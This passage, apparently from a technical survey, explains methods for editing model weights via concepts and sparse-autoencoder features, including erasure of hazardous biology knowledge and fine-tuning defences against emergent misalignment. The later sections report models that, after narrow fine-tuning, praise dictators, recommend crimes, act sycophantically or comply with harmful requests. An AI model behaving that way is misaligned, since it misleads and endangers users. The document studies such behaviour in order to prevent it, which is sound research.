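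λ × (the probe's error in predicting c′ from z′) + (distance from z to z′)

The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations, z′. Fine-tuning trains these later layers to respond to the edit by predicting the right label from z′. The earlier layers do not change.

On chest X-rays, correcting concepts did not help the original network, but it did help the fine-tuned one, and by more than it helped a concept bottleneck model. Even without corrections, the fine-tuned network scored slightly higher than the original, 0.808 against 0.789, on the same kind of ranking measure used for skin lesions. The task was to say whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding, and the concepts were the individual findings. Because the true concepts nearly determine the answer, the fine-tuned network's improvement is less surprising than the original network's failure to improve. Corrections did little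 for a post-hoc bottleneck model and sometimes made it worse.

This is write-back by training, but it makes the model responsive to concepts in general, so a user still has to supply the correction for each patient. To repair a flaw permanently, a developer could instead train the later layers on activations edited to make "dog" present or absent at random while the label stays the same, so that those layers learn to ignore it. Laguna and colleagues trained only with true concept values, so their results don't show whether this would work.

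### Language models with built-in concepts

Language models need far more concepts than a classifier of birds or X-rays. *Chat-CBM* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using a language model only to predict image labels. The model receives the concepts as words, so users can add, remove or correct them in a conversation. Its weights are frozen, so these edits last only while they are in the prompt.

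Other researchers build the concepts into the language model itself. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice. Currently, researchers mostly recover concepts after training, for instance with sparse autoencoders. The largest example of a model with built-in concepts is Steerling, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes as an additive concept bottleneck model with more than 100,000 concepts. Its developers hope to reach millions of concepts.

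Even a list of that size may be incomplete, and the usual fix is again to add a side path. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that trains the side path adversarially so that nothing can recover the named concepts from it. Koh and colleagues suggested the same fix in 2020. If this training works, deleting a concept from the bottleneck should remove most of its influence.

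However, a large vocabulary makes deletion harder. The volunteers in the pruning study chose from ten concepts for one label. In a vocabulary of 100,000 concepts, a single idea probably appears under many related names, and an editor who misses some of them leaves part of the behavior in place.

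## Concept directions and sparse features written into the weights

Researchers can often find a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept, even though most networks have no built-in list of concepts. An editor can then use that direction to change how the weights produce the concept or respond to it. Early methods took directions from a few examples, while newer ones mostly take them from sparse autoencoders, which supply thousands at once.

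### A layer as an associative memory

In 2020, David Bau and colleagues edited an image-generating network so that it drew trees where it would have drawn domes. They treated a layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored value for each key. In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues explain the idea with a single weight matrix W. The key k is the vector that the layer receives at one spot in the image, and the value Wk is the vector that it passes on. To turn domes into trees, the editor takes the key for "dome", k\*, and the value for "tree", v\*, and looks for new weights W′ such that W′k\* = v\*.

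Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the best one disturbs other inputs least. Let k₁, k₂, … be keys from ordinary inputs, and let Δ = W′ − W be the change. The problem is then:

- minimize ‖Δk₁‖² + ‖Δk₂‖² + …
- such that Δk\* = v\* − Wk\*

The ordinary keys affect the sum only through the matrix C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …, which records how heavily they use each direction. At the minimum, ΔC = λk\*ᵀ for some column vector λ, so Δ = λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes λ, which gives

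Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is a rank-one edit, like the repair of Qwen's loops.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, the ordinary keys are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the output for k\* = (1, 1) has to rise by 1. The formula raises the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, so the outputs for the ordinary keys rise by 0.3 and 0.9. Raising both weights by 0.5 would also work for k\*, but the ordinary outputs would rise by 1.5 and 0.5, and the sum of their squared changes would be 2.5 instead of 0.9. The formula puts most of the change where the ordinary keys have small values. It can't do much to limit these side effects when k\* points in a direction where all the ordinary keys are large.

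### Treating snow as road

Santurkar and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2021. One classifier often failed to recognize vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photo of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. They used the layer's inputs at the snowy patch as the keys and its outputs for the original road as the values. Because the layer was nonlinear, they took only the row vector from the formula and found the column vector by numerical optimization.

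On real photos of vehicles in snow, the edit improved accuracy for several classes, although the example showed only a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The edit could reduce accuracy on photos in which snow is a useful clue, such as photos of skis. Of the 50,000 ordinary test photos, 246 contained snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a difference of three photos. This is a better test of locality than accuracy on all 50,000, which three errors would barely change.

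A second edit corrected a model that classified household objects as iPods when they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" stuck to them. The edit mapped the written word to a blank patch and fixed every error in a test of six photos. Fine-tuning could also fix many of these errors, but it tended to cause new ones, such as on real iPods.

Kevin Meng and colleagues applied the formula to language models in 2022 with ROME (rank-one model editing), and in 2023 they extended it to many facts at once with MEMIT. The key represents the subject of a fact, and the value is a vector optimized to make the model give the new answer. That vector has no label, so the only readable part of the edit is the sentence that states the fact. ROME-type edits also tend to disturb other behavior.

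Erasing a whole topic this way is impractical. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that to erase uranium, an editor would have to list every fact about it stored in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge editing from concept erasure, which suppresses the model's representation of the concept itself and requires the editor to have the concept's directions.

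### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, give the usual equations:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a lists how active each feature is, and σ is a function that sets most of these numbers to zero. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes

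‖ĥ − h‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features inactive. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active features. The dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can give overlapping features separate entries. After training, a person or a language model names each feature from the texts that activate it or the words that its direction makes more likely.

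A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

An editor can write a feature edit into the weights by removing the feature's direction from a weight matrix, editing the weights that write or read the feature, or training the model until the feature stays inactive.

### Removing a direction

An editor can remove a feature's direction d from a matrix that writes to the residual stream by applying the formula from the loop repair to every column. This edit is imprecise because any other feature that partly points along d loses that part too, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

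Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, make a narrower version of this edit in the model's token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream. Their method, EMBER, collects the tokens from 300 Wikipedia sentences about a concept and 300 unrelated ones. It splits their embeddings into shared directions and keeps the directions that belong mainly to the concept's tokens. It then subtracts from each of these tokens only as much of a direction as the token contains:

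new e = e − δ × (the concept's part of e)

This is a patch. As in the loop repair, a strength above 1 often worked better than exact removal.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the edit changed at most 174 token embeddings per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. Averaged over 18 concepts, accuracy on four-option questions about the concept fell from 84.4% to 45.8%, and accuracy on related topics from 92.4% to 85.4%. When Suslik and colleagues replaced the same embeddings with an average embedding, the model still got 69.6% of the concept questions right, so the choice of direction matters.

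When combined with edits to the MLPs, the method could remove one use of a token while keeping another. One of Google's Gemma models still answered correctly about Prince Harry after losing Harry Potter. Damage was mostly limited to words closely related to the erased concept. After an edit that erased Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie. The edits cover only English tokens, so the concept may survive in other languages.

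### Editing the vectors that write a feature

Because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its output matrix's columns, an autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can read the columns too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this in a method called PISCES:

1. They find the words that each feature makes more or less likely, and keep the features whose words clearly belong to the concept. A person checks the selection.
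2. They run the autoencoder on every column and record how strongly the column activates each of these features.
3. For each feature, they select the columns that reach at least a fraction τ of the highest value, m.
4. In the selected columns, they set the feature to −μm, decode the result and put it in place of the old column.

If the highest value is 10, τ is 0.4 and μ is 1, a column with a value of 6 changes to −10, and a column with a value of 3 stays the same.

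They compared PISCES with MEMIT and with two methods based on training, RMU and ELM. RMU trains the model to move its activations on texts about the concept toward a random direction. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes ELM, which uses the model itself to classify text as related to the concept or not, and trains a low-rank update that makes related text less likely. The table gives averages over 11 concepts, as percentages of the unedited model's score.

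| Model and method | Target concept | Related topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 |

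PISCES did best on Gemma, mainly because it spared related topics. On Llama it was practically tied with RMU.

These scores come from open-ended questions. Suslik and colleagues found that PISCES does poorly on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognize the right answer, so they left it out of their main comparison. This is not too surprising, because PISCES picks features by the words they promote, which probably stops the model from producing an answer more than it removes the underlying knowledge.

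PISCES also depends on the dictionary having clear features for the concept. It worked best for concepts that had them, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which had none. Across the 11 concepts, the better the features matched the concept, the less the model could still answer about it after the edit (a correlation of −0.72).

The model tended to lose more general knowledge when a concept had more selected features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that reconstruction errors add up. These errors arise in the last step, which replaces each selected column with its decoded version, and a patch should avoid this loss.

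### Scaling the weights that read a feature

An editor can leave a feature in place and change the weights that read it. These are easy to identify just before a classifier's last layer, because only that layer reads the activations there. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder at this point in an image classifier with ten classes. If w_ij is the weight from activation j to class i, and c_j is the j-th number in the feature's direction, the edit that suppresses the feature is

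new w_ij = w_ij × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

With c_j = 0.5 and α = 1.5, the weight shrinks to a quarter of its original size. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature.

Suppressing the main feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. Flovik also estimates how much suppression a prediction can take. Leaving out the constant term, a class score of Σ w_ij x_j falls to zero at roughly

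α = (Σ w_ij x_j) / (Σ |c_j| w_ij x_j)

If the score is 6 and the sum below the line is 2, the whole score is gone at an α of about 3.

One feature responded to towers, both on churches and on tall, old petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognizing petrol pumps and slightly better at recognizing chain saws. Churches were almost unaffected, probably because they have other distinctive details, such as stained glass. An editor who relied on the feature's name, "tower", would probably have predicted a different result.

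A version of ROME and a steering method based on the same features suppressed classes about as well as Flovik's edit. The scaling rule is also fairly crude, because it shrinks a weight for every feature that uses the same activation. This did little harm with ten very different classes. In a test with 100 classes, the effects on other classes were larger but still limited.

### Replacing an MLP before editing it

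Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026), in *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, combine the rank-one formula with a more readable layer. They replaced one MLP in CodeLlama-7B, a model that writes code, with a transcoder. In a blind comparison of 50 units from each, they found a clear meaning for 33 of the transcoder's features and 4 of the MLP's units.

The task was to translate 600 Java functions into D, a fairly rare programming language, with ten tests for each function. The model got 57.5% right with its original MLP and 58.3% with a transcoder of 16,384 features, so the replacement itself did no measurable harm to accuracy. Xue and colleagues grouped the failures by error message and wrote a corrected translation for each of the four most common types. Their method, TCPE, turns each correction into an edit:

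1. The key is the transcoder's feature activations at the end of the Java code, averaged over several random preceding texts.
2. The value is an output vector that makes the corrected translation likely.
3. The ROME formula gives a change to the transcoder's decoder matrix, and TCPE applies it only to the columns of features that are active in the key.

Only 57 features were active for one common error, in which the model stored a string's length as the wrong type of integer. The features that Xue and colleagues inspected responded to tokens such as "str" and "string", so a person can see roughly what the edit will affect.

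The counts below follow from the percentages that Xue and colleagues report.

| Method | Targeted failures fixed | Correct translations broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 42 of 141 | 56 of 345 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 10 of 141 | 77 of 345 | 57.5% | 47.2% |
| LoRA | 41 of 141 | 36 of 345 | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| Examples in the prompt | 17 of 141 | 9 of 345 | 57.5% | 61.3% |
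| TCPE | 46 of 140 | 24 of 350 | 58.3% | 64.0% |

TCPE fixed about as many failures as ROME but broke fewer than half as many correct translations. Xue and colleagues conclude that ROME's side effects come from MLP units that mix several meanings.

The gain is probably a little smaller than it looks, because they tried eight cutoffs for counting a feature as active on the same 600 functions and used the best. The other seven gave accuracies between 61.5% and 62.5%. They also report that updating only the inactive features fixed almost nothing, which is expected because changing a decoder column has no effect on the output when its activation is zero.

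### Training until a feature stays silent

CRISP, a method by Ashuach and colleagues, fine-tunes the model with a loss that penalizes a feature's activity, without looking for the weights behind that feature. The autoencoder is needed only to compute this loss, so the finished model runs without it.

To choose features, CRISP compares a target corpus, such as papers on expert-level virology, with a corpus of harmless text from the same field. It first takes the features that are active on many more tokens of the target corpus than of the harmless one. It then keeps those with a high ratio of total activation:

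ρ = (total activation on target text) / (total activation on harmless text)

The ratio is needed because very common features can pass the first test by chance. A feature for commas might fire on 60,000 target tokens and 55,000 harmless ones. The difference of 5,000 is large, but the ratio is close to 1. A feature for viral replication might fire on 6,000 target tokens and 200 harmless ones, which gives a ratio of about 30 if its typical strength is the same on both sets.

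The loss has three parts, whose weights α, β and γ the developer chooses:

L = α L_unlearn + β L_retain + γ L_coherence

- **L_unlearn** is the average activity of the selected features on target text, plus a small penalty on the activity of all features there.
- **L_retain** is the average squared distance between the new and the original model's activations on harmless text.
- **L_coherence** is the same distance at the last layer, on a small set of sentences written for the purpose. It is meant to keep the model fluent when it writes about subjects close to the target.

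CRISP updates the weights through LoRA, which makes it a form of write-back by training.

Ashuach and colleagues tested it on WMDP, multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause biological or digital harm. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the biology questions. Related knowledge means high school and college biology. Language models rated fluency from 0 to 2.

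| Method | Target questions | Related knowledge | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

Guessing would give 25%, so CRISP removed most of the measurable target knowledge, while related knowledge fell by less than three points. The loss of fluency is more concerning, because the score fell by more than a third on harmless prompts about topics such as genetics and infection.

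On Gemma-2-2B, RMU lowered target accuracy to 27.8% and CRISP lowered it to 29.7%, but RMU also reduced accuracy on related knowledge by 6.5 points, compared with less than one point for CRISP. The methods' results were closer on the cybersecurity questions, where the unedited Llama model scored only 41%.

CRISP selects features without using their public labels. This was an advantage in Gemma, where it selected two features that a person choosing by label would have skipped. One has a label about flowers but also responds to texts about viral replication. The other has a label about financial crises but also responds to texts about poisoning and terrorism.

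### The methods on other concepts

Suslik and colleagues later compared these approaches on their 18 concepts, which include books, historical events and drugs. They tested RMU, CRISP and direction removal, for which they extracted directions from MLP activations and removed them from the MLP weights of several layers. They ran each method alone and together with their edit to the token embeddings. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions.

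| Method | Target concept | Related topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% | 65.0% |
| Direction removal | 43.8% | 75.1% | 58.7% |
| Direction removal + EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 59.3% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 62.0% |

Here RMU, which uses no readable features, beat CRISP in every column. On Gemma-2-2B, CRISP erased more than RMU (32.9% against 43.4%) and did similar damage to related topics. CRISP's clear lead in biology therefore doesn't seem to hold for concepts in general. Direction removal was the weakest of the three methods on both models.

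All three methods damaged related topics far more than CRISP had in the biology test, by 14 points or more on Llama. That may be because the questions covered subjects close to the erased concept, such as other fantasy novels. The embedding edit lowered target accuracy for every method and reduced the damage to related topics, so part of that damage probably came from editing the MLPs too heavily to compensate for knowledge stored elsewhere. The embedding edit also made the erased knowledge harder to relearn.

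### Features as a guide to layers

Features might also help researchers decide which part of an ordinary fine-tuning update to keep. In May 2026, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*. They fine-tuned the model on 3,865 number theory problems and took the difference between the new and old weights as the update. They looked in each layer for features that were more active on number theory than on other subjects. In 14 of the 34 layers, at least one feature was four or more times as active.

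They compared adding the update to all layers, adding it to only those 14, and adding only the part of it along the relevant features' directions to those 14.

| Edit | Number theory | Math subjects significantly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| Whole update, all layers | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Filtered update, 14 layers | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| Whole update, 14 layers | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

The filter kept at most 3.5% of the update, measured by size, and a dictionary 16 times larger didn't help. Lei and colleagues explain that an autoencoder's directions describe how a model represents information, while the update describes how its computation changes. They conclude that autoencoders are useful for diagnosing problems in a model but poorly suited to editing it.

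This seems right for their task, but it doesn't contradict the results of PISCES or CRISP. Suppressing a topic may take only a few directions, because the model already represents the topic and the edit only has to turn it off. Getting better at number theory requires new calculation steps, and there is no reason for these to lie along existing features. The filtered update also gained 4.3 points, which could be chance or a modest real effect.

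The evidence for choosing layers by feature is also somewhat fragile. When Lei and colleagues raised the cutoff from 4.0 to 4.5, three layers dropped out and all the significant improvements disappeared. But a hand-picked block of middle layers improved only three subjects, so the features seem to contain some information about where to edit.

### Features that only look important

More basically, an editor may pick features that mean nothing. In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) found that these massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer along a single direction.

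This distorts the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality. If a share w of the variation lies along the dominant direction and the autoencoder reconstructs that part almost perfectly, then

error reported ≈ (1 − w) × error on everything else

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

It also distorts the choice of features. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction from one feature, or from dozens that each point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Deleting one of those dozens upsets the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important. But the set is arbitrary, since in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

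To test how this affects edits, they chose five of the top 50 features and changed their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded if the model switched when the subject of the sentence changed between singular and plural, but not when some other noun did. They then tried two corrections. One ranked the features without those that point partly along the dominant direction. The other trained a new autoencoder on activations with that direction removed.

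| Model | Standard features | Corrected ranking | New autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

The corrections helped a lot in only one model. Success in Qwen stayed close to zero, so massive activations can't be the only obstacle there. Gemma, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation, never had the problem.

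These were edits to activations at run time, but a weight edit that starts from meaningless features would fail too. The problem probably doesn't undermine PISCES and CRISP, because both used public autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, in which Delisle and Tan found little distortion, and neither picks features by how much damage their removal does. It is a greater concern for Qwen models. In the public autoencoders for Qwen, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the reported error, unless one first removed the extreme activations.

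### Better labels and better steering

On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, SAE features performed worse than simple methods. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the features' labels caused much of the problem. They labeled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they labeled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches for each site.

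Steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference for several of the sites, and far above the earlier SAE results, but prompting still did better. Some of the gain may come from other changes. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench had used one strength for all. They also used simpler labels, which helped prompting too.

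The result agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding for golf and uranium that an edit works about as well as its features match the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering by features as controlled damage to a model, and so as more useful in research than in a finished product. One use they see is checking a feature's label, since turning up a feature labeled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. Someone editing a model can run the same check before changing any weights.

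## Removing a feature while the model trains

The edits described so far change a model that has already learned its task. A developer can also block or supply a feature during training. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to fit the data with that edit in place, so the developer doesn't need to work out which weights to change.

### Telling professors from nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, as input. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly, and nothing in the labels indicated that it was the wrong clue.

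Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature helps the classifier, and list the features that matter.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each listed feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

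Deleting the features one at a time to measure their effect would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation. If a feature has activation a and the classifier's error is L, then

change in L from deleting the feature ≈ −a × (slope of L with respect to a)

If a feature's activation is 2 and the slope of the error with respect to it is −0.3, deleting the feature would raise the error by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. To make this estimate more accurate, Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's activation.

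The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features on the list irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Lowest accuracy in any of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
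| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data (ideal) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was much better at identifying gender than profession. Deleting the gender features produced most of the improvement, and retraining then raised overall accuracy to the ideal level. Retraining used the same biased biographies, so the classifier would have learned to use gender again if those features had still been available.

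The procedure needed the readable features. When Marks and colleagues tried it with Pythia's individual units instead, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when a program used the balanced data to pick which 55 units to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that SHIFT also works on the larger Gemma-2-2B, with a language model judging the features instead of a person. The choice of features matters. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features for data artifacts during fine-tuning improved a clinical model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

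SHIFT is only partly write-back, because the deleted features must be set to zero every time the classifier runs. Later methods intervene only during training, so the finished model runs without any extra step.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Researchers have mostly tested these later methods on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. This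 suggests that the models had learned something about the kind of character who writes such code.

The test is hard because the narrow and broad behaviors are closely related. Researchers try to let the model learn the narrow behavior in the data, such as writing flawed code, without learning general malice.

### Projecting out a direction

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

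1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, run the old and new versions on the same texts, and record how their activations differ.
2. Break these differences down into a few main directions, or into sparse autoencoder features.
3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that most activate each direction, and select those that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again, removing the selected directions from the residual stream on every forward pass.
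5. Remove this projection once training ends.

With the selected directions as the columns of Q, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the projection is

new h = h − QQᵀh

When only one direction is removed, this is the subtraction from the loop repair with α = 1, applied to activations instead of weights. Later layers can't use the direction, so strengthening it doesn't help the model fit the data. Once the projection is turned off, the direction should be about as active as it was before fine-tuning.

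*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general Qwen2.5-32B model, using one direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf used several directions, taken from the original model before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf told the model that the speaker was reckless or careful, had it read identical answers in both cases, and compared the activations.

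| Experiment | Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Nadaf | Harmful advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The random controls are the best evidence in the table because they show that the reduction comes from these particular directions. The two experiments used different questions, so their rates aren't comparable.

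The effect on the intended task is less clear. Drake and Eberstadt's model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control, though they trained only one model of each kind. In Nadaf's experiment, the narrow behavior vanished too, falling from 90.2% to zero. Giving reckless advice may be part of what the removed directions represent. Nadaf also measured both behaviors with the same alignment ratings, so a model that became well behaved in general would automatically fail the narrow test. Losing the ability to give reckless advice does little harm in practice, but the result doesn't show that the method can separate a useful skill from a harmful trait.

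Nadaf also tested whether it would be enough to remove the unwanted directions from the weight updates of the matrices that write to the residual stream, leaving the activations alone. This had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without it. The model could still use the directions, and training could probably make them more active indirectly by changing the inputs to weights that already wrote them. Removing the directions seems to work only when it makes them useless to the model during training.

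The projection's effect also depended on timing. It removed only about a third of the misalignment when Nadaf applied it to a model that had already learned the harmful advice.

### Adding the unwanted direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 2025. Their method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and takes it away afterward. The direction is a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find one, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one against it. The persona vector v is the average activation on answers that show the trait minus the average on answers that don't. During fine-tuning, the residual stream at one layer becomes

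new h = h + αv

Adding the feature during training and removing it can both work because each reduces the training pressure to learn the trait. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the activation along v is 5, and the original model produces 1.

| Intervention during training | What the weights learn to add | Activation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Project out v | about 0 | about 1 |
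| Subtract 4 | 8 | 9 |

If the intervention already supplies the missing 4, training has nothing left to add along v. If it projects v out, learning along v brings no benefit. Subtracting v, as in the last row, makes the weights compensate, even though it looks like a way to suppress the trait.

Drake and Eberstadt saw this failure in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that they trained on bad medical advice. Subtracting the misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs. When they instead subtracted random directions of the same length, the share was 15% to 19%.

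They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful, but their experiment subtracted a fixed amount instead of projecting the direction out. Nadaf's projection eliminated the misalignment caused by training on openly harmful advice, which suggests that the subtraction caused the backfire. This isn't certain, because the two experiments also differed in model size and fine-tuning method.

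### Partial prevention and changed refusals

Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait's score to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results of repeating the training with the strongest steering they tried.

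| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
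| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly prevented the misbehavior, and it hardly reduced hallucination on Llama. Tang and colleagues stopped at a strength of 3, and stronger steering might have worked better, since Riché and colleagues got their best results at 5.

The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. This mostly helped, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently damaged the models' refusals, and steering prevented much of that damage. For sycophancy, results improved on some safety tests and worsened on others. The larger Qwen model's compliance with a second set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most about two points in any series of tests, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training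 run, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Keeping a useful trait

Riché and colleagues built nine training sets that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, to test whether these methods can keep the wanted one. One set consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

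On average, preventative steering gave a better compromise between the two traits than CAFT did, but the uncertainty was large. Riché and colleagues had also modified CAFT, taking its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, partly to keep the wanted trait out of them.

They also tried replacing the persona vector with a LoRA adapter that already produces the unwanted trait. The adapter stays frozen during training, and the developer discards it afterward. This suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but preserved less of the wanted traits. It also worked for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model doesn't know. Persona vectors are hard to compute for such traits because the model has to show the trait first.

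### Penalizing features instead of removing them

A milder option is to let the model use the unwanted features but penalize it for strengthening them. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and listed the sparse autoencoder features whose activity changed most. They then tested each feature by steering, and kept 20 that made the original model misaligned when steered in one direction and made the fine-tuned model less misaligned when steered in the opposite direction.

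For a feature that misalignment makes more active, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

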